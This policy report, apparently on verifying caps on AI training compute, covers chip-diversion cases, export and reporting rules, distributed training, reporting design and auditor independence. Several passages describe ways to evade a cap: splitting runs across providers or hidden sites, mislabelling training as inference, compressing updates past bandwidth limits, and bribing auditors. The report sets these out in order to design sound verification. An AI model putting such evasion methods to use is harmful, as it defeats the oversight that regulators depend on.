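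The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. That September, American officials visited a Malaysian subsidiary's data centre and found some chips still in their boxes, which made them suspect diversion but did not prove it, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國*, a Taiwanese news report. The department asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials that June, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

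On 23 November 2026, the department put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on its Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that any had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex. Officials announced no charges against Megaspeed in their statement on the investigation, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. UA.News' *Nvidia Blackwell systems installed at Shanghai data center* reports that the Shanghai data centre with the GB300 rack has business ties to Megaspeed, but that Bloomberg found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted that equipment.

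Spreading work across suppliers only delays detection, because the invoices and usage logs still exist. But about two years passed between the start of the Megaspeed case and the listing, far longer than most training runs take. Regular reports would shorten this delay more than investigations prompted by suspicion. The November 2026 US rule on remote access already counts capacity across linked data centres, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

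### Training across distant sites

Chips in a training run constantly exchange results, which is hard to do over long distances. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, one full update in 16-bit numbers is about 810 gigabytes, which takes 65 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If the chips calculate for five seconds between exchanges, they are idle 93% of the time.

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site train alone for hundreds of steps before the sites merge their results. With one exchange every 500 steps, waiting in this example falls to under 3%. However, the sites' copies of the model diverge between merges, so the model may learn a little less from the same amount of compute.

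Published training runs over the ordinary internet are still small. Transformer mentions a DiLoCo run that produced a model with 10 billion parameters. INTELLECT-1, a 2024 model of the same size, took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Its developer, Prime Intellect, reported that machines on up to three continents spent 83–96% of their time calculating. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens in what its developers described in 2026 as the largest run of this kind so far. Those figures imply roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 200 times less than 10^26.

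Large companies can do much more over private fibre. Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, and OpenAI says it did the same with GPT-4.5. Transformer could not find a figure for how much efficiency is lost by splitting training across sites, but infers that the loss is substantial because companies still pursue giant sites.

Spreading a run across declared data centres does not evade a compute cap, because compute accounting counts chip-hours at every declared site. But several hidden sites could do the work of one large one. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. Heim and Pilz reply that the fibre between sites would be easy to notice. Their argument is good for ordinary training, which sends heavy traffic between sites, but weaker for methods that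 exchange results less often.

For declared chips that are supposed to do only inference, Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips and the outside. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links and an external link that is fast enough for text answers but too slow for training updates. At 10 megabits per second, which should be enough for the group's text, an 810-gigabyte update would take seven and a half days to send. Compression weakens the limit, since an update a hundred times smaller would take under two hours. The limit would also obstruct legitimate services that handle video.

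### More capability without a larger run

Reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability for little extra compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model and about 147,000 more, or 5%, to turn it into R1, a model that reasons step by step. The score of an experimental version trained by reinforcement learning alone rose from 15.6% to over 70% on a mathematics competition. Developers have since used far more compute for this stage, so a cap that counts it would capture more of the total compute. But much of the work is generating answers, which looks like inference. Transformer notes that the work also needs fewer exchanges between chips, so it is easier to spread over several sites.

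Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another (the teacher), can take less compute still. In 2025 a Stanford-led team fine-tuned an existing model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked examples, using reasoning generated by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the resulting model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics. Distillation requires that someone has already trained both the original model and the teacher, so the company that sells access to the teacher is in the best position to detect it. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

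A finished model can also perform better with more compute per question. When OpenAI tested its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles in December 2024, the score rose from 75.7% to 87.5% with 172 times as much compute per puzzle. None of that compute counts towards a cap on training. It appears in a provider's usage records, so a separate limit on inference could cover it. Scher and Thiergart think future agreements may need to address both inference and later stages of training.

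Compute records don't show improvements in algorithms. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Later work from MIT suggests that small models have gained much less from these improvements than large ones.

Unlike smuggling, these gains let a developer get around a cap on training compute without breaking any rule. A regulator could keep lowering the limit to compensate. If the eight-month trend held for four years, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.6 × 10^24, which a single GB300 rack could reach in a little over eight months. Inspectors would then have to account for individual racks, and the limit would apply to many universities and ordinary companies. A regulator could instead leave the limit unchanged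 and test what finished models can do, but it would first have to know which models below the limit to test.

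## What must be reported today, and is it enough?

A verifier can't add up a developer's compute until somebody reports it. As of December 2026, the main American and European rules require developers and chip suppliers to report different things. None requires both a developer and its compute provider to report figures for the same training run, so a true figure from one is unlikely to contradict a false figure from the other.

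### Two American rules that came to nothing

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the US Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies with a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s, had to report its location and computing power. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

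The Commerce Department proposed the other rule, for cloud companies, in January 2024. American providers and foreign resellers of their services would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when Biden left office. Even if both rules had survived, they would seldom have produced two reports of the same training run, because the cloud rule covered only foreign customers.

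### Who reports what

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | To whom | How often | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US remote-access rule: licences | Chip suppliers, and operators of data centres outside the US | More than 12 million TPP of access for companies based in China or other listed countries | BIS | Before a sale or change of use | BIS reviews each application |
| US remote-access rule: monthly reports | Suppliers of chips to US-based companies in five countries | Each covered transaction | BIS | Monthly | BIS can inspect the supplier's records |
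| EU AI Act | Developers | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Once per model, within two weeks | The Commission can demand documents and test the model |
| California SB 53 | Developers | Training compute above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | State Office of Emergency Services | Incidents within 15 days; risk summaries about every three months | No routine check |
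| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers | Much like California's | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents within 72 hours | The new office oversees developers |
| Malaysia, announced | Data centres | Not stated | Government | Not stated | Not stated |

The EU and the American states regulate developers. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception.

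The Commission's 2025 guidelines let a developer estimate its training compute from its chips or from its model, provided it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. This margin does little harm when the threshold only decides who must take extra precautions, since the largest models exceed it several times over. It would matter a great deal under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, because a developer that declared 8 × 10^25 could have used 1.04 × 10^26 and broken the cap.

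California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. They must report serious safety incidents, and the larger ones must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They do not have to tell the state how many operations a run took, although whether the law applies depends on that number and developers calculate it themselves. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, is similar, and so is Illinois's SB 315, except that it also requires outside audits.

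The US remote-access rule and Malaysia's plan apply to hardware instead. Malaysia's data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, but the brief account in The Vanguard USA gives no threshold or start date. The two figures would be more useful together, because a site that declares 5,000 H100s but draws enough power for 20,000 would need to explain the difference.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

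From October 2023, US rules restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China. The rules did not expressly mention renting, so Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips could apparently still rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly becoming some of the top importers of American AI chips.

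BIS responded with an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect before the agency considers public comments. It released the text on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS relied on a 2018 export-control law to skip the usual consultation, though the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS's announcement (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes that wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

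Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. National Law Review counts 22 embargoed countries, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names 24.

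A data centre cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several linked sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that sites are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system, even if the connection between them is only digital. Use through an intermediary also counts, such as when a Singaporean start-up rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the same applies if the start-up only supplies the Chinese company with models.

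Whether the supplier "knows" any of this depends largely on what it has asked. BIS expects it to obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer, and to be able to produce that information later. If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot, BIS treats this as a red flag. If the supplier goes ahead without resolving the doubt, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use.

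The duties continue after delivery. If the operator of a data centre in Thailand first serves local banks and later rents more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips. The operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient about this rule.

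BIS also reinterpreted its 2023 rule. It now says that "for an entity" always covered chips for a data centre where a company from a listed country was the only user or used more than half of the total compute. This test has no minimum size, so it covers a data centre with 600 H100s that rents 400 of them to a Chinese company, even though the data centre is well below 12 million TPP. Under this interpretation, companies that read the rule more narrowly may have been breaking it for three years, and BIS wants them to come forward.

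### How much compute is 12 million TPP?

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. It can perform twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is the same in either format.

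Dividing 12 million by 15,832 shows that 758 H100s would exceed the threshold. Four of Nvidia's GB300 racks would also exceed it, according to National Law Review. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second, or 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take them more than ten years.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. By comparison, the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that BIS never enforced and has now formally withdrawn, would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. A low threshold makes sense if the aim is to limit what Chinese developers can build, because in about five months 758 H100s could supply the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek needed for V3.

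The threshold measures how many chips a customer can use, and nobody has to report what the customer does with them. The threshold also applies to each data centre or linked group separately. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers and have 2,100 chips without exceeding the threshold at any of them. If it pooled the chips for one training run, the three sites might count as linked, but no single provider would know that.

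### Monthly reports from five countries

The rule treats Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as having a higher than usual risk of diversion. Any supplier of advanced chips to these countries now needs a licence, whoever rents the computing power, unless the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. Microsoft, for example, can still equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence. The supplier must report each transaction made under this exclusion to BIS by the first business day of the following month.

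According to a second article in National Law Review (2026), the report includes the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any further end users, the product's name and export classification, its TPP, the quantity and the date. A verifier could use this to build a partial inventory of American-owned chips in the region.

That list doesn't include serial numbers, although BIS has long required them for other goods. BIS's *Part 743*, the chapter of its regulations on special reports, requires exporters of certain high-performance computers to list serial numbers and sign a statement that the report is accurate. Exporters of thermal cameras must give serial numbers too. The omission matters more for AI chips than it would for cameras, because a serial number was the clue that linked the GB300 rack in Shanghai to its manufacturer.

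### The deadline, the exception and the legal doubt

Data centres already serving companies from the listed countries above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so the main threat is that they will be unable to buy more American chips. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

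The licence requirement exempts computing power that a customer uses only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop. The supplier must file details with BIS, including the customer and the TPP. Katten found a contradiction, because the rule's introduction says that data centres serving such systems may continue for 90 days but will then need a licence. The exemption also depends on a claim about workload, which the rule does not provide for checking. A verifier would need workload classification to tell whether chips declared for recommending videos are sometimes used to train a language model.

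BIS may not have the legal power to do all of this. It previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS then supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have extended its powers to remote use. The Congressional Budget Office wrote in its cost estimate, *H.R. 2683, Remote Access Security Act*, that BIS was not authorised to require licences or impose penalties when foreigners use technology remotely. Congress has not passed the bill. A company that challenged the rule in court could cite both the old advice and the cost estimate.

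BIS can answer that the rule regulates chips. It has clear authority over where exported hardware goes and what people use it for, and the rule's text describes the new control as a "logical extension" of existing ones. This argument is fairly strong for a new shipment but weaker for a Malaysian operator whose chips arrived two years ago and who has only signed a new tenant. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments significant but contestable.

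### What the filings leave out

The present reporting duties fall well short of what is needed to check a limit on compute. The November rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. It therefore does not apply to a Chinese company that rents from a site in Virginia, or to an American developer that trains at home. The state laws don't require developers to report the size of a training run either, so the European Commission may be the only authority that the American developer must tell. The developer may not have to tell anyone if it keeps the model for its own use and never offers it in Europe.

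None of the duties in the table requires anyone to report chip-hours. Developers report or apply a total for each model, which a verifier cannot check without knowing how long the chips ran. Suppliers report chips, but not how much the chips are used. The November rule does give data centres around the world a legal reason to find out who owns their customers and to keep the records. A compute report could be built on those records.

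### A report that a verifier could use

A usable system would have the developer and the provider each file a report about the same quarter with the same verifier.

| | Developer's report | Provider's report |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Legal name and ultimate parent | The customer's name and ultimate parent, and any reseller in between |
| Chips | Type and number used at each site | Type, number and serial numbers at each site |
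| Use | Chip-hours for training, for inference and for everything else | Total chip-hours from the meter |
| Large runs | FLOP, number format, utilisation, dates, and any earlier model it builds on | Dates on which the customer had enough connected chips for such a run |
| Supporting evidence | Hash of the detailed job log | Hash of the metering log |

The hashes commit both sides to their logs, which stay private unless the verifier has a question.

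The trigger for the provider's report should be chip-hours over the past twelve months, since a customer could stay just under a quarterly trigger every quarter. Suppose the limit on a training run is 10^26 FLOP, and a provider must report any customer that uses a tenth of that. At 40% utilisation, a tenth is about 6.9 million H100-hours, or 790 H100s running all year. To complete the forbidden run within a year without triggering a report, the customer would have to divide it among more than ten providers. The November rule's trigger of 12 million TPP is almost the same size, so a provider that already watches for it would be looking for much the same customers.

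Quarterly reports, due 30 days after the quarter ends, would give just enough warning of a run of 10^26 FLOP on 20,000 chips. Such a run takes 145 days, and in the worst case no one would have to report it until about ten days before it finished. On 100,000 chips the run takes 29 days and could finish before any report was due. Developers and providers should therefore also give notice before a run that will use more than, say, half the limit.

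Comparing the two reports is mostly subtraction. Suppose Cedar reports 44 million chip-hours for Alder in one quarter, and Elm, a second provider, reports 22 million. Alder declares 42 million for its training run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, 14 million for inference, and 5 million for experiments and failed jobs. The providers' total is 66 million and Alder's is 61 million, so 5 million chip-hours are unexplained.

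A gap of 5 million chip-hours would be about 7 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation and 1.8 × 10^25 at full speed. That is too little to hide a run of 10^26 FLOP, so the verifier could start with a letter asking for an explanation. A gap of 60 million chip-hours could hide such a run and would warrant an inspection.

Matching totals would not show that Alder had labelled the work honestly. Its 14 million hours of "inference" could be another 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training. The verifier would have to test the label by classifying the workload or by re-running part of it. Matching would still limit how much work Alder could mislabel and help the verifier identify which work to check.

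When a developer owns its chips, the second report has to come from someone other than a compute provider. The chip seller could report the serial numbers, which would give the verifier the total capacity, and the electricity supplier could report how much power the site used. These reports are weaker evidence than a provider's meter, but they would still let the verifier catch a developer that left a whole cluster out of its own report.

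Only the verifier should see the two reports together, since they reveal the dates and sizes of large runs. It could publish industry-wide totals after a delay of a few quarters. Export-control law already keeps licence applications confidential, so companies are used to giving the US government secrets of this kind. They would be less willing to give them to an international body with Chinese and American staff.

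### The danger of too many reports

More reporting can leave a regulator knowing less. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts showed that fining banks for failing to report suspicious transactions leads them to report too many. If missing a case would cost a bank $10 million and a report costs $1,000 to write, the bank saves money by reporting any transaction with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being criminal. Larger fines lower that threshold and make each report less informative. Investigators then have to find the few important reports among thousands of defensive ones.

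Takáts found American data consistent with his model and suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. The number of reports has kept growing since, and American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year.

The compute report described above avoids most of this problem because the provider reports every customer whose metered use exceeds the threshold, whether or not it suspects them. The number of customers to report would also be manageable. If all of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count were H100s, and customers rented them in the smallest lots that trigger a report, there would be about 26,000. The real number would be far lower, since a few companies use a large share of the chips.

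Reports of suspected training would be much more like the banks' reports. If undeclared training were rare, three out of four flags from Rahman and Tajdari's classifier could be false, even at its ordinary setting. A provider afraid of a fine would make the classifier more sensitive and send every flag to the regulator. A better rule would let the regulator ask for classifier results when the chip-hours don't match, and require a written reason for any report that a provider files on suspicion alone.

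People can also evade a fixed reporting threshold by splitting their activity into smaller parts. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so people who want to avoid a report make several smaller deposits. Congress made it a crime to split deposits for that purpose, and a compute law would need a similar offence for customers who split their work among providers to avoid reporting.

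The November rule could also make suppliers too cautious. Because BIS assumes the worst about a data centre that cannot answer questions, suppliers have a reason to demand far more paperwork than BIS will read. Some may refuse customers with any connection to China, as banks sometimes close the accounts of whole groups to avoid the cost of checking each customer. BIS might welcome such refusals, but they would push these customers towards suppliers who ask fewer questions and keep worse records.

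### Is compute the right trigger?

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that regulators should stop using compute to decide whom to regulate. They think training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do, citing the gains from reinforcement learning and from using more compute when a model answers. They also warn that a compute threshold can burden harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

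Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many of the risks come from how a company behaves, such as how it guards its weights or uses unreleased models internally, rather than from the size of any single model. They would regulate companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion a year.

Their criticism of thresholds is largely right, and the evidence on distillation and better algorithms supports it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler partly answer it in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is a crude guide to risk, but argue that, unlike most alternatives, it can be estimated by a developer before training and checked by an outsider. They would use it as a first filter to select models for closer evaluation, and would base any safety requirements on that evaluation.

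A spending threshold would also miss some of the people a compute limit is meant to catch. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million H100-hours, which cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. A newcomer or a front company could pay that and stay far below $1 billion. A chip supplier or cloud company would find the spending test hard to apply because it can't see a customer's research budget. It does know how many chips it has supplied.

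Which measure to use depends on what the report is for. Spending or revenue is the better test for deciding which companies must write safety plans, and California already combines revenue with compute. Checking a limit on compute, however, requires counting compute. A regulator could require reports from every developer above the spending line, whatever the size of its runs, and from every provider with a customer above 6.9 million chip-hours. The first duty would cover a large company that makes its progress through many medium-sized runs, and the second would cover an unknown company.

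## Who should do the auditing, and who should pay?

A mismatch between Alder's report and Cedar's is useful only if whoever finds it is willing to disclose it. An auditor that hopes Alder will hire it again next year has a reason to accept a weak explanation. The best evidence on how much harm this does and how to prevent it comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to have an outside auditor inspect them every year. Auditors visit three times, measure pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and report to the plant and the state regulator. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its auditor. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator certified auditors and could decertify them for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three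 years in a row.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants in the state's two largest cities. They moved about half of the plants, chosen at random, to the new system, which differed in four ways:

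1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to pay for real measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

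Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at plants still on the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over it. Auditors had also placed 73% of the plants just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

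Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report false compliance. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both systems at once. They reported more honestly when the plant had not hired them, so better auditors can't explain the result. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the backchecks.

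About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants on the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the four authors belong, puts the fall at 28%. Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because honest audits changed behaviour only where a serious penalty was likely. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in less than 10% when a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

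The researchers estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, that the cleaner air and water were worth $7,300. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment across the state. J-PAL reports that software now picks the auditor and that plants pay a fixed price.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The researchers doubt that higher fees alone would have done much, because an unsupervised auditor could have kept the extra money without doing a better audit. They also warn that the backcheckers might have begun to collude with auditors if the experiment had run longer than two years. Neither system dealt with the roughly 30% of plants that filed no audit in a given year.

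### What carries over to compute

Central payment carries over most easily, because it works the same way for five companies as for 500. Random assignment works less well because few organisations could audit a frontier developer, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms. Some of those organisations already do business with a frontier developer, and after excluding them a regulator might have only two or three to choose from. Alder still couldn't dismiss its auditor, but the auditor could expect to be assigned to Alder again and might want to stay on good terms.

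Assignments should also last longer than a year, because a new auditor would need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer financial audit assignments for the same reason. They add that auditors have more reputation to lose in a market with few firms, but that American experience shows reputation is not enough without regulation. Enron's auditor, for example, worked in a market with few firms.

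The colleges could backcheck a measurement by repeating it ten days later because the factory was still running, but nobody can remeasure last month's chip-hours. A second auditor would have to work from logs that Alder had already sealed with a hash, and rerun some of the declared jobs.

A 20% sample may also be too small. Suppose an auditor approves 300 records and a second team rechecks 60 at random. If 30 of the 300 are false, the second team is almost certain to find at least one. The chance falls to about 49% if three are false and 20% if only one is. Gujarat's auditors falsified so many readings that a small sample was enough to expose them. But one false compute record could hide an entire training run, so the second team should recheck every large job and large gap that the first auditor accepted.

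The accuracy bonus would be worth having, but it wouldn't outweigh a serious bribe. In Gujarat the difference between the best and worst pay was about $350 per audit. A developer hiding a run that cost $140 million in chip rental could offer an auditor far more than any plausible bonus. The auditor would also need to fear losing its licence, and the second team would need to be hard to bribe too.

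### Five possible verifiers

The table gives rough judgements about who could verify a limit on compute. An international inspectorate makes sense mainly for agreements between countries, while the other options could also work within a single country.

| Verifier | Access | Skill | Independence | Secrecy | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Strong, if a law grants it | Hard to recruit on public salaries | Good towards companies, weaker towards politicians | Good, with vetted staff and confidentiality laws | Depends on its budget |
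| International inspectorate | Whatever states agree to | Staff from many countries | Best between rival states | Hardest, since some staff come from rival states | Does not exist yet |
| Licensed private verifiers | Set by the licence or contract | Can pay market salaries | Poor if the developer chooses and pays | Depends on contracts, and they have other clients | Could grow quickly |
| Insurers | Can demand records before they offer cover | Good at pricing risk, less so at AI | They lose money on a bad judgement, but compete for customers | Depends on contracts | Plenty of money, few AI specialists |
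| Non-profit evaluators | Whatever developers allow | High on models, lower on data centres | No fees, but they need developers' goodwill | Varies | Small |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, because there are only about five frontier developers, a government agency could assess them faster and more independently than a private industry that would have to start from scratch. It discusses a plan for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, to test models before release, but notes that developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. Developers could wait out an understaffed compute inspectorate in the same way if it had a similar deadline.

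Supporters of private oversight object that officials understand AI less well than the companies do. That objection is a good one for writing safety rules, but comparing invoices with serial numbers takes much less knowledge of frontier research. Political pressure is the bigger danger for a compute agency, because a government that wants its own companies to win a race may not want to discover that one of them has exceeded a limit.

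A foreign government would have the same suspicion, which is the main argument for an international inspectorate. By Shavit's estimate, it would need only 232 inspectors to sample the world's chips. But it would need the consent of the countries it inspects, and each would worry about inspectors from rival countries.

### Licensed verifiers and insurers

Private verifiers have the most support among American legislators. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who proposed that governments license private regulators and make developers pay for their services. Dean Ball developed a similar scheme, and the non-profit Fathom turned it into model legislation. The licensed bodies are called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Competition is supposed to keep their technical standards up to date.

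The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has already passed a law for a pilot with up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company defend itself in court. In September, California's governor signed one bill to create a framework for IVOs and another to set up a register of AI auditors. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the California bills.

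LawAI objects that in most of these schemes, the developer would choose and pay the IVO that certifies it. A licence does not solve this problem, since the regulator in Gujarat had certified all the auditors who filed false readings there. Even Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that evaluators who depended on AI companies for revenue could start "rubber-stamping stuff" if the government did not supervise them.

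From January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which Miles Brundage leads, endorsed the bill. Requiring audits is better than not requiring them, but a developer that commissions its own audit can look for a lenient firm, much as Gujarat's plants did.

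LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own money. Insurers have inspected dangerous machinery before. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. Koivula and Tlaie think insurers could offer lower premiums to AI companies that undergo credible assessments, but only if the law makes clear who is liable for harm. They also note that an AI accident could affect many countries at once, which makes it harder to insure than a car crash.

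Insurance works less well for compute limits than for boilers. Insurers pay for damage, and a developer can exceed 10^26 FLOP without harming anyone, so an insurer has little reason to care about a breach unless it makes a claim more likely. If one breach could decide a race between states, no insurer could cover the loss.

### Auditors already at work

The closest equivalent to a compute auditor today may be a consultant who checks chip exports to the Gulf. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) discloses that the firm is the Commerce Department's approved third-party security consultant for a supercomputer at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia. The controls there are based on the conditions of the US export licence. The paper's second example is the Abu Dhabi company G42, whose controls the same team helped design while at another firm.

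Alvarez & Marsal want such consultants to become a regular part of chip exports, and acknowledge that they would profit from this. They say the approach is already working, but their evidence is two projects they took part in. Both had strong government backing and individually negotiated licence conditions, which they admit the next projects probably won't have. They leave open how to accredit consultants, control their conflicts of interest, avoid relying on a few firms and decide who is liable for mistakes.

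In the United States, outside auditing is still voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord encourages each company to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

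On 3 December, the companies agreed with officials to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, and said they would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA (2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls the accord nonbinding. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, which was the most damaging feature of the old Gujarat system.

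Anthropic had already gone further in September, following up Amodei's proposal by announcing that it would embed evaluators from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. But Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anthropic is paying for the evaluators directly because it considers the work urgent, though it wrote on its blog that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

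### The strain on independence

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that tests frontier models, runs on donations. Its *Featured Research* states that it accepts no payment for evaluating models. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, up from $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC.

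METR is funded by donations, but it still depends on developers for access to unreleased models and free use of others. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can stop cooperating.

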